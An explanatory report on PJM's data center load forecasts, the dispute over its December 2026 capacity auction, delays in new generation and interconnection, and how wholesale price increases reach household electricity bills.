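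The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of public offices and one residents' organization from Pennsylvania, Illinois, Maryland, Delaware and Ohio, told FERC that the surge in data centers "has imposed costs for transmission expansion on all customers in the region." They were supporting a November 2025 complaint in which the market monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM can refuse to add large data centers until it has enough transmission and capacity to serve them reliably. The advocates gave no total for these costs, but they cited testimony from ComEd, the largest utility in Illinois, that requests to connect large customers had grown from 80 MW in 2019 to 8,272 MW in 2025.

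On July 17, advocates from five states told FERC that its June 2026 order on large loads failed to address who should pay for network upgrades, the reinforcements to the shared grid that a new customer makes necessary (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Charging a data center for a substation that serves only its own site is fairly easy. The cost of a stronger line fifty miles away is harder to assign, because the line also serves other customers and may have been due for replacement anyway.

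Utilities tend to focus on the shortage of power plants. ComEd blamed higher bills on supply costs in PJM, and its chief executive, Gil Quiniones, said that "generation companies and grid operators must step up to increase capacity," Bloomberg reported. More generation would help lower energy and capacity prices, but the question of who pays for transmission lines would remain. Utilities have a financial interest in that question because they earn a regulated return on the transmission they build.

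The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, has supported proposals for data centers to bring their own generation, according to Latitude Media. A power plant next to a data center could reduce the need for new transmission lines, while one elsewhere in PJM might increase it. On rates, the industry argues that a large customer helps pay for the existing grid, as in the example above. Kay and colleagues consider the effect on these fixed costs ambiguous. E3 notes that some of the largest increases in retail rates have come where load fell, and that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found similar results, except in PJM.

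In November 2026, PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review could show where a nearby plant would make a new line unnecessary. If PJM still needs the line, FERC would have to decide separately how much of its cost the data center should pay.

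## How reliable are the forecasts of data center demand?

PJM's forecasts of data center load have been fairly accurate a few months ahead, but its forecasts for later years have changed by thousands of megawatts between editions. Capacity auctions rely on these longer-range forecasts, and customers pay for the capacity PJM buys even if the expected data centers open late or not at all. In the fall of 2026, utilities lowered their forecasts so much that analysts thought PJM might need less than a tenth of the emergency capacity it had planned to buy.

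### How PJM builds the forecast

Each year, PJM publishes a 20-year forecast. It starts with statistical models of residential, commercial and industrial use. For the January 2026 edition, PJM (2026) fitted these models to data from 2015 through 2024, added an economic forecast from Moody's Analytics, and simulated 403 weather scenarios based on the years 1994 through 2024. Consultants supplied forecasts for electric vehicles and for customers' own solar panels and batteries.

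Data centers fit these models poorly because they are new, very large, and only loosely tied to the local economy, so PJM forecasts them separately. According to *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney 2026), PJM subtracts known data center load from the historical data, forecasts everything else, and then adds the load from existing and new data centers. It also runs the models with data center load left in the historical data. Comparing the two runs shows how much data center load exceeds the amount "embedded" in the ordinary trend. In Mooney's simplified example, the trend already covers about 44 percent of data center load in the final year. Embedded load therefore includes some future growth as well as existing sites.

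Utilities send PJM the figures for new data centers each September. PJM tightened its checks on these figures for the 2026 forecast. A project now counts as "firm" only if it has an electric service obligation or a construction commitment, and only firm projects can affect the capacity auction. PJM reduces the figures for other projects according to their chance of completion, Power Magazine reported.

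PJM also assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of the capacity it requested, unless the utility can support a different figure. If a firm project requests 1,000 MW and its demand grows steadily over those 36 months, PJM would count about 233 MW after one year, 467 MW after two and 700 MW after three. Finally, PJM compares the total with national projections and checks whether the economic forecast already includes some of the same growth.

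In the fall of 2025, utilities asked PJM to include 32,391 MW of large loads for 2028. After these checks, the forecast for the 2028/2029 auction included 21,470 MW of data center load, of which 16,436 MW was above the embedded trend. PJM therefore cut the utilities' total by between a third and a half, depending on whether their figures included existing sites. PJM (2025) described the result as "significantly lower" than what utilities had submitted.

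### How speculative and duplicate projects get in

A developer looking for a site may ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. The Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the extra requests "ghost projects." Suppose a developer applies in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania to build one 500 MW data center. If each utility counted the project in full, PJM would receive 1,500 MW of requests for 500 MW of load, whereas giving it a one-in-three chance in each forecast would produce the right total. A signed commitment screens out the duplicates only if it costs enough that the developer would not sign three of them.

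Utilities have also used different standards for deciding which projects to report. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential utility customers, criticized this in an October 2025 letter to PJM's board, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*. The office compared the surge in requests to the Oklahoma land rush of 1889 and pointed out that utilities profit from building transmission lines, while their customers bear much of the risk if the new load never appears.

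The letter compared the utilities' requests with the additions already in PJM's 2025 forecast.

| Year | Large-load additions in the 2025 forecast, MW | Utilities' requests, fall 2025, MW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13,668 | 21,402 | 57% |
| 2028 | 19,320 | 32,391 | 68% |
| 2030 | 32,795 | 60,117 | 83% |
| 2032 | 48,531 | 81,463 | 68% |

The requests for 2030 exceeded some forecasts for the entire country. The US Department of Energy had estimated that data centers would add 50 GW of demand nationwide by 2030, with about 15 GW of it in PJM. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel compared the cost of meeting the requests with construction spending. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, the 32 GW requested for 2028 would cost about $1 trillion, while the largest technology companies were on track to spend $325 billion on US data centers in 2025. The requested data centers would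 therefore take about three years of national spending at that rate, in a region with about a fifth of the country's population.

The spending comparison is persuasive for 2028 but weaker for later years if investment keeps growing. The office's other arguments are harder to quantify. It expected more efficient chips to reduce power use, and developers to move some projects to the western United States, since AI models can be trained far from users.

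### How the forecasts have changed

In 2025, PJM projected that large loads would add about 33 GW by 2030, nearly all of it from data centers, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025). In its 2026 edition, PJM lowered its forecast of the overall summer peak for every year through 2032, including cuts of 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031.

Stricter treatment of large loads explains only part of the reduction in the forecast. It lowered the forecast 2026 peak by 0.7 percent, while weaker economic growth lowered it by 0.5 percent and fewer electric vehicles by 0.1 percent, Utility Dive reported. The smaller reduction for 2031 suggests that PJM postponed much of the growth in its forecast rather than ruling it out. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, explains that PJM moves uncommitted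 projects to more than three years out.

Long-range forecasts remain very high. PJM's 2026 forecast shows the summer peak rising by 65,733 MW in ten years, to 222,106 MW in 2036. In August, PJM projected that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That growth equals about 45 percent of the peak PJM forecast for 2026, but it is less than the utilities had requested for 2032.

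The January revision came a month after the 2027/2028 auction, in which PJM fell about 6,600 MW short of its target, by the R Street Institute's count. The new forecast lowered the summer 2027 peak by about 4,000 MW, which would have cut the shortfall to roughly 2,600 MW, Utility Dive reported. The R Street Institute saw this as proof that the check on financial commitments works. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies did not think it meant demand was weakening.

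The timing of the auction probably did not cost customers anything, because PJM would have missed its target even with the lower forecast, and the price would still have reached the cap. But PJM had used the higher forecast to tell the public how severe the shortage was.

### Forecast and actual load

In May, PJM (2026) published its first comparison of forecast and actual data center load. The figures below are for the July 2025 peak in the four utility areas that have data for both forecast and actual load.

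| Area | Forecast, MW | Actual, MW | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, mostly Virginia | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| American Electric Power, Ohio and other states | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| ComEd, northern Illinois | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| PSEG, New Jersey | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

Data centers used more power than PJM expected, mainly in the Dominion area. This makes it unlikely that ghost projects inflated demand in the 2025/2026 auction, which set the capacity price in early 2026. The market monitor counted 7,927 MW of data center load in that auction, and actual data center load in the four areas was already slightly above that in the second month of the delivery year.

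The comparison is a much weaker test of the forecasts for later auctions. PJM published the 2025 forecast in January 2025, only six months before the July peak, when most of the data centers that would run that summer already existed or were close to opening. Dominion's area also made up 68 percent of the actual load. PJM expects Dominion's share to fall to about 36 percent by 2030, so most of the load will be in areas with less of a record to check forecasts against.

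The data have other gaps. Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that utilities supplied the figures for actual load and that some of the earlier forecasts may include more than data centers. PJM withheld the result for Baltimore because it came from a single customer. In *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*, comments written for the Maryland advocate, Sussler (2026) asks whether utilities measure load the same way and whether PJM adjusted the figures for weather. Sussler also wants PJM to track delays and cancellations. Without that record, an area's forecast could appear accurate because unexpected growth at one site made up for a canceled project at another.

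PJM also underestimated the summer peak in 2025. It forecast 154 GW, but load exceeded 160 GW during a June heat wave by PJM's preliminary count, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Exceeds Forecast Summer Peak Load During June Heat Wave*. The market monitor puts the year's highest hour lower, at 156.3 GW. The forecast assumed normal weather, so this error offers little evidence about data centers.

### The revision in the fall of 2026

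Exelon, which owns ComEd and several other utilities in PJM, announced the first large reduction on July 30. It told investors that "high probability" projects in its territories had fallen from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to 11 GW. *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), an August letter from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, reports this reduction and argues that PJM's current forecast might be too high. Exelon's 7 GW reduction cannot simply be subtracted from that forecast, because PJM had already discounted or delayed many of the projects utilities reported.

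Utilities sent PJM their new requests in September. Exelon, Dominion, American Electric Power, PPL, FirstEnergy, PSEG, Duke, Duquesne, AES's Dayton utility and three Virginia electric cooperatives presented theirs on September 29, according to meeting records in PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee*. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that, by early November, Jefferies analysts estimated these lower forecasts could reduce the backstop procurement, PJM's planned emergency purchase of new supply, from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.

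Cutting the purchase by 6,170 MW, or 91 percent, would require a much smaller percentage cut in data center growth. In the July 2026 auction, each megawatt of forecast peak load required about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity, so the forecast would have to be about 6,600 MW lower. That is 4 percent of the expected 2028/2029 peak, or 31 percent of the data center load included in it. The shortage was small compared with the total capacity required, so a moderate reduction in the forecast could eliminate most of it.

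Utilities had several reasons to report less demand. PJM had changed the process for its 2027 forecast, and its new request form asked utilities to list existing and planned loads separately and describe any state review (Mooney 2026, *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline*). PJM's board had also ordered more work on duplicate requests and more disclosure. PJM hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to examine the utilities' figures (Bobbio 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*).

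Before the September submissions, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked the state's utility regulator to limit them to data centers that were certain to open and had committed to pay their full share of infrastructure costs (*Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*). Its August letter also cited worsening prospects for local approval. Developers may still plan to build nearly as much as before if stricter rules caused most of the reduction, but demand itself has weakened if the cause was local opposition or canceled projects.

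The 630 MW figure is also the low end of an estimate. PJM still has to finish its own review and normally publishes the final forecast in January or February.

### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM scheduled its 2029/2030 auction to open on December 9, weeks before that new forecast. In its August letter, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to keep the option of lowering the auction's target once the September submissions were available.

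Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, refused on September 1 to change the target. He wrote that doing so would require special permission from FERC and make the schedule uncertain. He also expected little benefit to customers, because load would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the cap.

In the July auction, supply was 6,831 MW below the target, and on PJM's demand curve the price would have stayed at the cap until supply was about 1 percent above the target. For the price to start falling, the forecast would have had to be about 9,000 MW lower, which means roughly two fifths less data center load. The reduction behind the lowest Jefferies estimate would not have been enough. If supply in the December auction is similar, Mills is probably right that an ordinary forecast update would not lower the price.

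Mills also wrote that a separate PJM proposal would solve much of the problem. According to an August letter from PJM (2026), its board had told staff to leave new large loads out of auction demand from 2029/2030 on. New large loads meant any growth in large loads beyond the forecast used for 2028/2029. Mills described an exception for data centers that bring their own capacity. But PJM needed FERC's approval, and FERC rejected most of PJM's large load plan that fall.

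On November 18, consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. The market monitor also asked for a delay. They warned that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that PJM's board declined to delay the auction. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a delay just days beforehand "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole." She said the price cap protected customers and warned that removing data center demand could leave PJM with less capacity.

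Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then took the request to FERC on November 27. They asked for a separate auction in which data center companies would pay for the capacity they need. They argued that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year began and that it had held earlier auctions much closer to delivery. They wanted a quick decision because FERC might be unable to order refunds or a new auction afterward.

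PJM answered on November 30 that FERC could not reasonably decide on such a "sweeping change" in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. It also argued that uncertainty about data centers is no different from other uncertainties in its forecasts. As of December 2, PJM still planned to open the auction on December 9, and the advocates' request was still pending before FERC.

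The price cap is a weaker objection to the November request than to the August one, because removing data centers would take far more than 9,000 MW out of the forecast and could bring the price well below the cap. Removing them reduced the total cost by $6.3 billion in the market monitor's test of the July auction. Conboy's concern about reliability is more serious. If PJM leaves data centers out of the regular auction and they open anyway, someone has to secure capacity for them or cut their power when supply is short. The advocates' separate auction is meant to provide that capacity, but PJM has not designed one or shown that enough new plants would take part.

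Exelon proposed another way to rely less on long-range forecasts. In November it asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" auction, according to Howland (2026), in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. A prompt auction takes place shortly before the delivery year, when it is clearer which data centers will open but too late to build a power plant in response to the price.

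### Which mistake costs more?

If a forecast is too high, customers may pay for capacity and power lines they do not need, and if it is too low, the region may not have enough power in extreme weather. The 2028/2029 auction left PJM with an expected reserve margin of 14.7 percent, below its target of 20 percent. With the same plants, the margin would be about 21 percent if peak load turned out 9,000 MW below the forecast and about 9 percent if it turned out 9,000 MW above.

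An overly high forecast costs customers the most when supply is near the target, because the demand curve is steep there. If the new forecasts bring PJM back to that point, mistakes about individual data centers will affect the price more than they do now.

A forecast that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high, because PJM can buy less capacity in later auctions but cannot get a new plant built in a few months. A small underestimate would not necessarily cause blackouts, since PJM can pay customers to use less power, as it did in the June 2025 heat wave, and can draw on its reserves. These options would run out sooner if PJM underestimated load by several thousand megawatts in a region with little spare capacity.

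This difference is a good reason for PJM to forecast high, but it does not justify accepting every request or charging all customers for the extra caution. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel has proposed counting a project only if it meets uniform contract and financial requirements. It also wants data centers to reach milestones before they connect, such as controlling a site and being able to obtain equipment. Strict requirements could exclude some data centers that eventually open, especially those planned several years ahead. PJM could use a higher forecast to study future power lines and count only committed projects when it sets the auction target, as it already does in part with firm and non-firm loads.

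National load forecasts through 2030 could be too high or too low, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), although even cautious estimates show faster growth than in recent years. Lahvis and colleagues found that uncertainty about data center growth discourages investment in new supply, and frequent revisions add to that uncertainty. The planned backstop purchase in PJM shrank from 6,800 MW to possibly 630 MW in about three months, while a company building a gas plant there would need customers for decades.

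## Why is new generation not keeping up with demand?

A data center can open about two years after construction starts, but a developer who begins planning a large gas plant today would probably not finish it before the early 2030s. Record capacity prices can't close that gap quickly. In the three auctions with a price cap, which cover delivery years through May 2029, new plants and upgrades supplied about 3,970 MW of capacity, while PJM's forecasts added about 13,500 MW of data center load.

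### How long a gas plant takes

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| PJM's connection review | One to two years after a review cycle starts |
| Turbine | Delivery in 2029 or later for many new orders |
| State and local permits | No fixed limit |
| Construction | Roughly two to three years |

Some of these steps overlap, because a developer can order a turbine and apply for permits during PJM's review. Even so, developers who applied by the latest deadline, April 27, 2026, can expect connection agreements in 2028. If they wait for an agreement before starting construction, their plants will open in 2030 or 2031.

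The delay was even longer for a developer who wanted to respond to the first high capacity price, which PJM published on July 30, 2024. Without a project already in line, that developer would also have waited until 2028 for an agreement, so the plant would open six or seven years after the price appeared. PJM's last four auctions had lead times of 10 to 23 months, but even the usual three years would be too short for a gas plant with no turbine on order.

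Gas turbines are scarce because a few companies make nearly all the large ones. GE Vernova, one of the biggest, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, enough to fill its factories into 2029. Developers are now seeking to connect about the same amount of gas capacity in PJM alone.

Gas plants also cost twice as much to build as they did two years ago and three times as much as four years ago, according to an interview in Inside Climate News' *Natural Gas Dominates PJM’s First Reformed Grid Queue, Driven by Data-Center Demand*. At the recent price of about $3,000 per kilowatt, a 1,000 MW plant costs $3 billion. If PJM counts 79 percent of its output as dependable, the plant earns about $94 million a year in capacity payments at the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day. Investors who need 10 percent of the construction cost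 each year, or $300 million, would have to earn the other $206 million from energy sales. The auction guarantees the capacity price for only one year.

A higher price might not be enough either. PJM had considered a cap of $555 per megawatt-day for its backstop procurement. At that price, the same plant would receive about $160 million a year. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, called that price "likely insufficient" by itself to get efficient gas plants built, Power Magazine reported.

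### Retirements and the plants that stayed open

Old plants began closing well before the shortage appeared. In 2023, PJM warned that 40 GW of generation, about a fifth of the region's capacity, could retire by 2030, and that developers might not replace it fast enough. The region's generating capacity eligible for the auctions fell from 198,727 MW for 2021/2022 to 186,134 MW for 2025/2026, according to PJM. It then rose to 193,379 MW for 2028/2029. These figures count plants at full output, before PJM reduces the totals to accredited capacity.

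High prices have affected existing plants fastest. In the year after the July 2024 auction, owners of 17 generating units totaling about 1,100 MW canceled plans to retire them, according to PJM (2025). Other owners are switching coal plants to gas. These conversions supplied roughly 2,000 MW in the July 2026 auction, about four times as much as new plants and upgrades combined, but they mostly preserve existing capacity.

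The federal government has also kept plants from closing, though this can only slow the loss of supply. On May 30, 2025, just before the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia was due to shut down, the Department of Energy declared an emergency in parts of PJM and ordered the plant to stay available. Consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, New Jersey and Illinois challenged the order in their *Request for Rehearing* (Joint Consumer Advocates, 2025).

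A closed plant leaves behind a valuable grid connection. In early 2026, FERC approved a proposal that makes it easier to transfer the connection rights to a replacement plant, according to PJM. The replacement can then use existing transmission lines.

### The connection queue

Before a plant can connect, PJM has to study whether its output would overload the grid and which upgrades the developer must pay for. PJM used to study projects in the order they applied. This encouraged developers to apply early with projects they might never build, and each withdrawal could change the costs for everyone behind it. If three plants share a $90 million line upgrade and one drops out, each remaining plant's share rises from $30 million to $45 million. That may cause another to leave and force PJM to redo its studies.

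By 2022 the backlog was so large that PJM effectively stopped studying new applications while it cleared the old ones. *PJM Stalled the Clean Energy Transition*, from Advanced Energy United, a group that represents clean energy companies, argues that this left the region unprepared just as data center demand took off. It adds that PJM's new process takes one to two years, although FERC requires grid operators to finish studies in 150 days. That comparison is a little unfair, because the one to two years cover the whole process up to a signed agreement and the 150 days cover only one study.

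PJM now reviews projects in groups called cycles. To enter a cycle, developers must put down deposits and show that they control the site. PJM also uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to check applications, but it hasn't yet determined how much time the tool saves.

The first full cycle has shrunk quickly. The April figures below are from PJM (2026), except nuclear, which is from News From The States. The August figures are from PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), and the September figures are from PJM (2026).

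| | Applied by April | Accepted in August | Remaining in late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 811 | 715 | 617 |
| Total, GW | 220 | 201.5 | 168.6 |
| Gas, GW | 105.8 | 99.8 | 81.1 |
| Storage, GW | 66.5 | 60.0 | 50.1 |
| Nuclear, GW | 18 | 17.3 | 17.6 |

Developers withdrew almost a quarter of the proposed capacity before the first study phase began on September 28. Those who withdrew by then got their readiness deposits back, so some may have applied only to keep their options open. More are likely to withdraw when they learn what their grid upgrades will cost.

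The older backlog is nearly gone. PJM expects to finish reviewing the last group of projects in it, Transition Cycle 2, in early 2027. It had hoped to process those projects by the end of 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*.

### Approved but unbuilt

Projects that get through the queue may still not be built. Since 2020, developers have signed connection agreements for about 103 GW of projects in PJM. Only 23 GW was in service by the spring of 2026, and 54 GW had not started construction, according to News From The States. PJM has processed more than 300 GW since 2020, so less than 8 percent of that capacity is running. At the same rate, the 168.6 GW in the new cycle would add about 13 GW of working capacity. The rate could be higher, since many approved projects may still open and the new cycle screens out weaker ones.

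Glen Thomas, president of the power plant owners' group P3, put the total capacity of the unbuilt projects at more than 55 GW in the spring. PJM reported 51 GW in August and 49 GW at the end of September. The decline could reflect plants that opened, projects that developers canceled, or both.

Most of the 49 GW is solar, wind and batteries, which PJM credits with less dependable output than the same amount of gas. In one recent batch of agreements, solar and wind made up 81 percent of the output. The batch totaled 17.4 GW of output but only 8.4 GW of capacity, Energy-Storage.news reported. If the 49 GW has a similar mix, it includes about 24 GW of capacity. Nationally, developers later withdrew 41 percent of projects that had signed agreements, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. The same withdrawal rate in PJM would leave about 14 GW, and PJM's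 ratings for solar and wind could reduce that further.

News From The States reported that developers most often cite permits as the reason for delays. A solar farm or gas plant may need approval from a county board, a state siting agency and an environmental regulator, and PJM has no authority over any of them. Canary Media also reports financing and expensive grid upgrades as causes.

Changes to federal tax credits have made solar and wind projects harder to finance. Under the July 2025 tax law, these projects can claim the main credits only if they began construction by July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027. Approved projects that missed the first deadline have little time to meet the second. Most solar and wind projects in the new cycle will miss both deadlines because their agreements are not due until 2028. This may help explain why solar, wind and solar-storage hybrids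 make up only 11 percent of that cycle. Batteries can still receive credits into the 2030s, subject to limits on Chinese components.

Delayed power lines are another obstacle. PJM reported that delays in transmission upgrades significantly affected how much capacity the mid-Atlantic area and Dominion's territory could import in the 2028/2029 auction. A new plant in Ohio is less useful to Northern Virginia if the lines between them are full.

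### What the fast-track reviews can deliver

PJM has created two ways for selected plants to get through the queue sooner. FERC approved the first, a one-time priority review called the Reliability Resource Initiative, in February 2025 over the objections of renewable energy developers, according to Utility Dive. PJM chose 51 projects totaling 9.3 GW, and PA Environment Daily (2025) reported that 39 were upgrades to existing plants and 12 were new construction. The selected projects include 2,275 MW of batteries. They also include one wind farm but no solar projects, according to E&E News' *PJM prioritizes 51 projects to meet rising power demand*.

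Upgrades suit this kind of review because the owner already has a site and a grid connection. PJM added the projects to Transition Cycle 2, so they should receive agreements in early 2027. PJM expected most of them to be running by 2030 and the rest by 2031.

The second route, the Expedited Interconnection Track, opened on July 31, 2026. PJM can accept up to ten projects in 2026 and another ten in 2027. Each must provide at least 250 MW of accredited capacity and be able to start operating within three years. A state authority, such as the governor, must also commit to helping speed up the project's permits. PJM aims to sign an agreement within ten months of the application.

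ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought PJM might announce all ten of the 2026 projects in October, Utility Dive reported. PJM (2026) reported that it had accepted three by October 8.

| Project | State | Type | Nameplate capacity, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne | Pennsylvania | Battery | 860 |
| Galion | Ohio | Battery | 800 |
| Hunterstown | Pennsylvania | Gas plant upgrade | 455 |

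All three should open in mid-2029, around the time the 2028/2029 delivery year ends. Together they must provide at least 750 MW of accredited capacity, or 11 percent of that year's shortfall. If PJM fills all 20 places and every plant opens, the track would add at least 5,000 MW, and the last plants would open around 2030.

The power producer Vistra argued that the fast track's entry requirements favored utilities. Other opponents said the track could delay ordinary projects and take up room on the grid, leaving those projects with more expensive upgrades. FERC dismissed the concerns about delays and upgrade costs as "speculative." But if PJM gives spare room on a power line to a fast-track plant, another developer could then have to pay for a bigger line.

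PJM has made less use of another shortcut, surplus interconnection, which lets a new plant share an existing plant's grid connection when that plant is not using all of it. For example, a battery beside a solar farm can send out power after sunset. *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's program has had limited results, while two other grid operators, MISO and SPP, are studying about 15 GW and 14 GW of such projects, most of them batteries. Observers told Howland that PJM's current rules hinder projects that combine two technologies.

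### Producers, regulators and developers disagree about the cause

Thomas considers the generation shortage "yesterday's concern." In his view, plenty of developers are ready to build, but lenders will not finance a multibillion-dollar plant that has no long-term buyer, especially while capacity prices are capped. He wants data centers to sign long-term contracts and regulators to speed up new transmission lines. When PJM asked in April which developers were willing to contract directly with large customers, it received responses representing more than 130 GW.

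That shows interest, but expressing interest costs a developer very little. Many of those projects are probably in PJM's review cycle too, so the totals should not be added together. Thomas's group also represents companies that profit from existing plants while supply is tight. Still, his point about contracts is strong, because a single year's capacity price does little to support a loan that takes decades to repay.

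The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, focuses on demand instead. It calls the region's lack of capacity to serve large data centers "a simple factual issue" and would make them wait until supply exists or bring their own. It is also suspicious of calls for a "holistic review" of PJM's markets, a phrase it says many people use as a euphemism for raising prices. It does want plants that replace retiring ones to get through the connection queue faster.

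Current and former FERC commissioners gave several explanations after PJM missed its reserve target in December 2025. David Rosner blamed barriers to connection and financing, and found it troubling that the region could not add five or six big plants within a few years. David LaCerte blamed a lack of gas pipelines and policies that forced coal plants to retire. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, thought data center demand was growing faster than anyone could realistically build, Utility Dive reported. In a later statement published by FERC, Rosner said developers, utilities and states must take the steps that put "steel in the ground."

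Developers and analysts also blame the price cap and frequent rule changes. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, told reporters that the cap arose from concern that developers could not build in time to benefit from a higher price. The cap may matter more for plants that could open in 2030 or later, because their owners must predict now whether prices will still be capped then.

The causes of delay differ by type of plant. Projects totaling 49 GW, most of them solar, wind and batteries, have already cleared the queue, so permits, financing and tax credits better explain their delays. But most of the proposed gas plants are still under review, and the long pause in new applications took away years that they could have used to obtain permits and turbines. Faster reviews would have helped more in 2022 than they will now, because turbine shortages have since become another cause of delay.

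The monitor's explanation applies to every kind of plant. Even if the interconnection queue worked perfectly, data centers could still come online sooner than new gas plants. But delaying data centers would not get plants built unless the data centers' owners then signed contracts for new supply.

### Pennsylvania's worst case

Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission (PUC) hired the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics to examine what happens if supply continues to lag demand. For the study, *Assessing Electricity Resource Adequacy in Pennsylvania and PJM*, published on September 14, 2026, Synapse and two partner firms first modeled which plants would operate through 2040, then tested how often supply would fall short through 2030.

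They measured reliability by the expected number of days per year with a shortage. PJM's standard of one day in ten years equals 0.1.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Shortage days in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No further data center growth | Below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's January 2026 load forecast, no new policies, gradual improvement in supply | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data centers than PJM forecast, supply constrained through 2040 | 13.20 |

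In the Reference scenario, PJM could expect a shortage about once every 20 months. Both that scenario and the worst case miss PJM's standard every year from 2027 through 2030. The contrast with the scenario without new data centers supports the monitor's view that demand growth is causing the shortage, although slow construction limits how much growth the region can handle.

The worst case requires data centers to add more than 200 million MWh of annual demand in a single year, between 2029 and 2030, while construction of new plants remains slow. By comparison, all of Pennsylvania used about 150 million MWh in 2025. The increase equals almost 23,000 MW of constant load, more than all the data center load in PJM's forecast for 2028/2029.

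Synapse presents this scenario as a worst case, so the 13 days are not a prediction. The result combines high demand with low supply, so that figure alone does not show how much each contributes. PJM and the states would have several years to respond, for example by delaying new connections.

The Reference scenario is more useful for planning, but it may also be too pessimistic. It relies on PJM's January forecast, and two weeks after the study appeared, utilities presented new figures that analysts expect to lower that forecast considerably. *The Next Decade in PJM*, an earlier Synapse Energy Economics study for a clean energy trade group, also found that the region would face reliability problems by 2030 if it added few renewables, batteries and other newer technologies.

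### When could supply catch up?

PJM expects demand to grow by up to 70,000 MW by 2038, or about 5,800 MW a year. At the ratio of capacity to demand PJM used in its latest auction, meeting that growth would take about 5,500 MW of new accredited capacity every year. The best of the last three auctions brought in 2,669 MW, and the latest brought in 525 MW. The region would have to add about twice the best of those results every year, plus enough to replace plants that retire.

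Three more years of growth at that rate would add about 16,500 MW to the 6,831 MW shortfall for 2028/2029, bringing the total need to roughly 23,300 MW by the 2031/2032 delivery year. The two fast-track programs could supply about 14,300 MW by then if PJM fills every place with a project of the minimum size, every project opens on time, and the full 9,300 MW from the priority review counts as dependable. Approved projects and the first plants from the new cycle would have to provide the other 9,000 MW.

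For the shortage to end by 2031, developers would have to secure buyers and turbines in 2027 and 2028, before some of them have a connection agreement. States would have to issue permits during the same two years, and owners would have to keep most of their old plants running into the 2030s. If any of this slips by a year or two, the shortage will probably last beyond 2031.

Slower demand growth would help sooner than any new gas plant. If PJM adopts the low end of what analysts expect from the utilities' new forecasts, most of the 2028/2029 shortfall would disappear, and the batteries and upgrades due in mid-2029 could cover much of the rest.

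## How much of the increase reaches household bills?

Household bills in PJM's region have risen much less than 76 percent. In New Jersey, the largest increase came in June 2025, when the first record capacity price took effect and average bills rose 17 to 20 percent. Average bills changed by less than 2 percent in June 2026. Winter Storm Fern had little effect on them because the state's utilities had fixed households' supply prices in advance.

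### What $58.75 per MWh would cost a household

Suppose a household uses 700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month and paid 18 cents per kWh in early 2025, for a bill of $126. Wholesale power accounted for about $54 of that. The rest covered local distribution lines, taxes, state programs and the supplier's own costs. The table shows how the bill would have changed if the supplier had passed on the full wholesale increase at once.

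| Part of the monthly bill | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale power | $54.45 | $95.57 |
| Local delivery, taxes and other charges | $71.55 | $71.55 |
| Total | $126.00 | $167.12 |

The bill rises by about $41, or 33 percent. This is less than the 76 percent rise in wholesale prices because more than half of the bill does not depend on the wholesale market. Energy accounts for about $30 of the increase, capacity for $10, and everything else for $1.

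Few households pay wholesale prices month by month. In New Jersey, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Ohio, utilities mostly buy power in the market instead of owning plants. Customers can choose a competing supplier or stay on the utility's default service, for which the utility buys power ahead of time.

Every February, New Jersey holds an auction that sets the price of a third of the default supply for three years. Suppose the three current contracts each cost 9 cents per kWh and the next auction closes at 12 cents. The average rises to 10 cents, which adds $7 a month for the household above. If the next two auctions also close at 12 cents, the increase grows to $14 and then $21.

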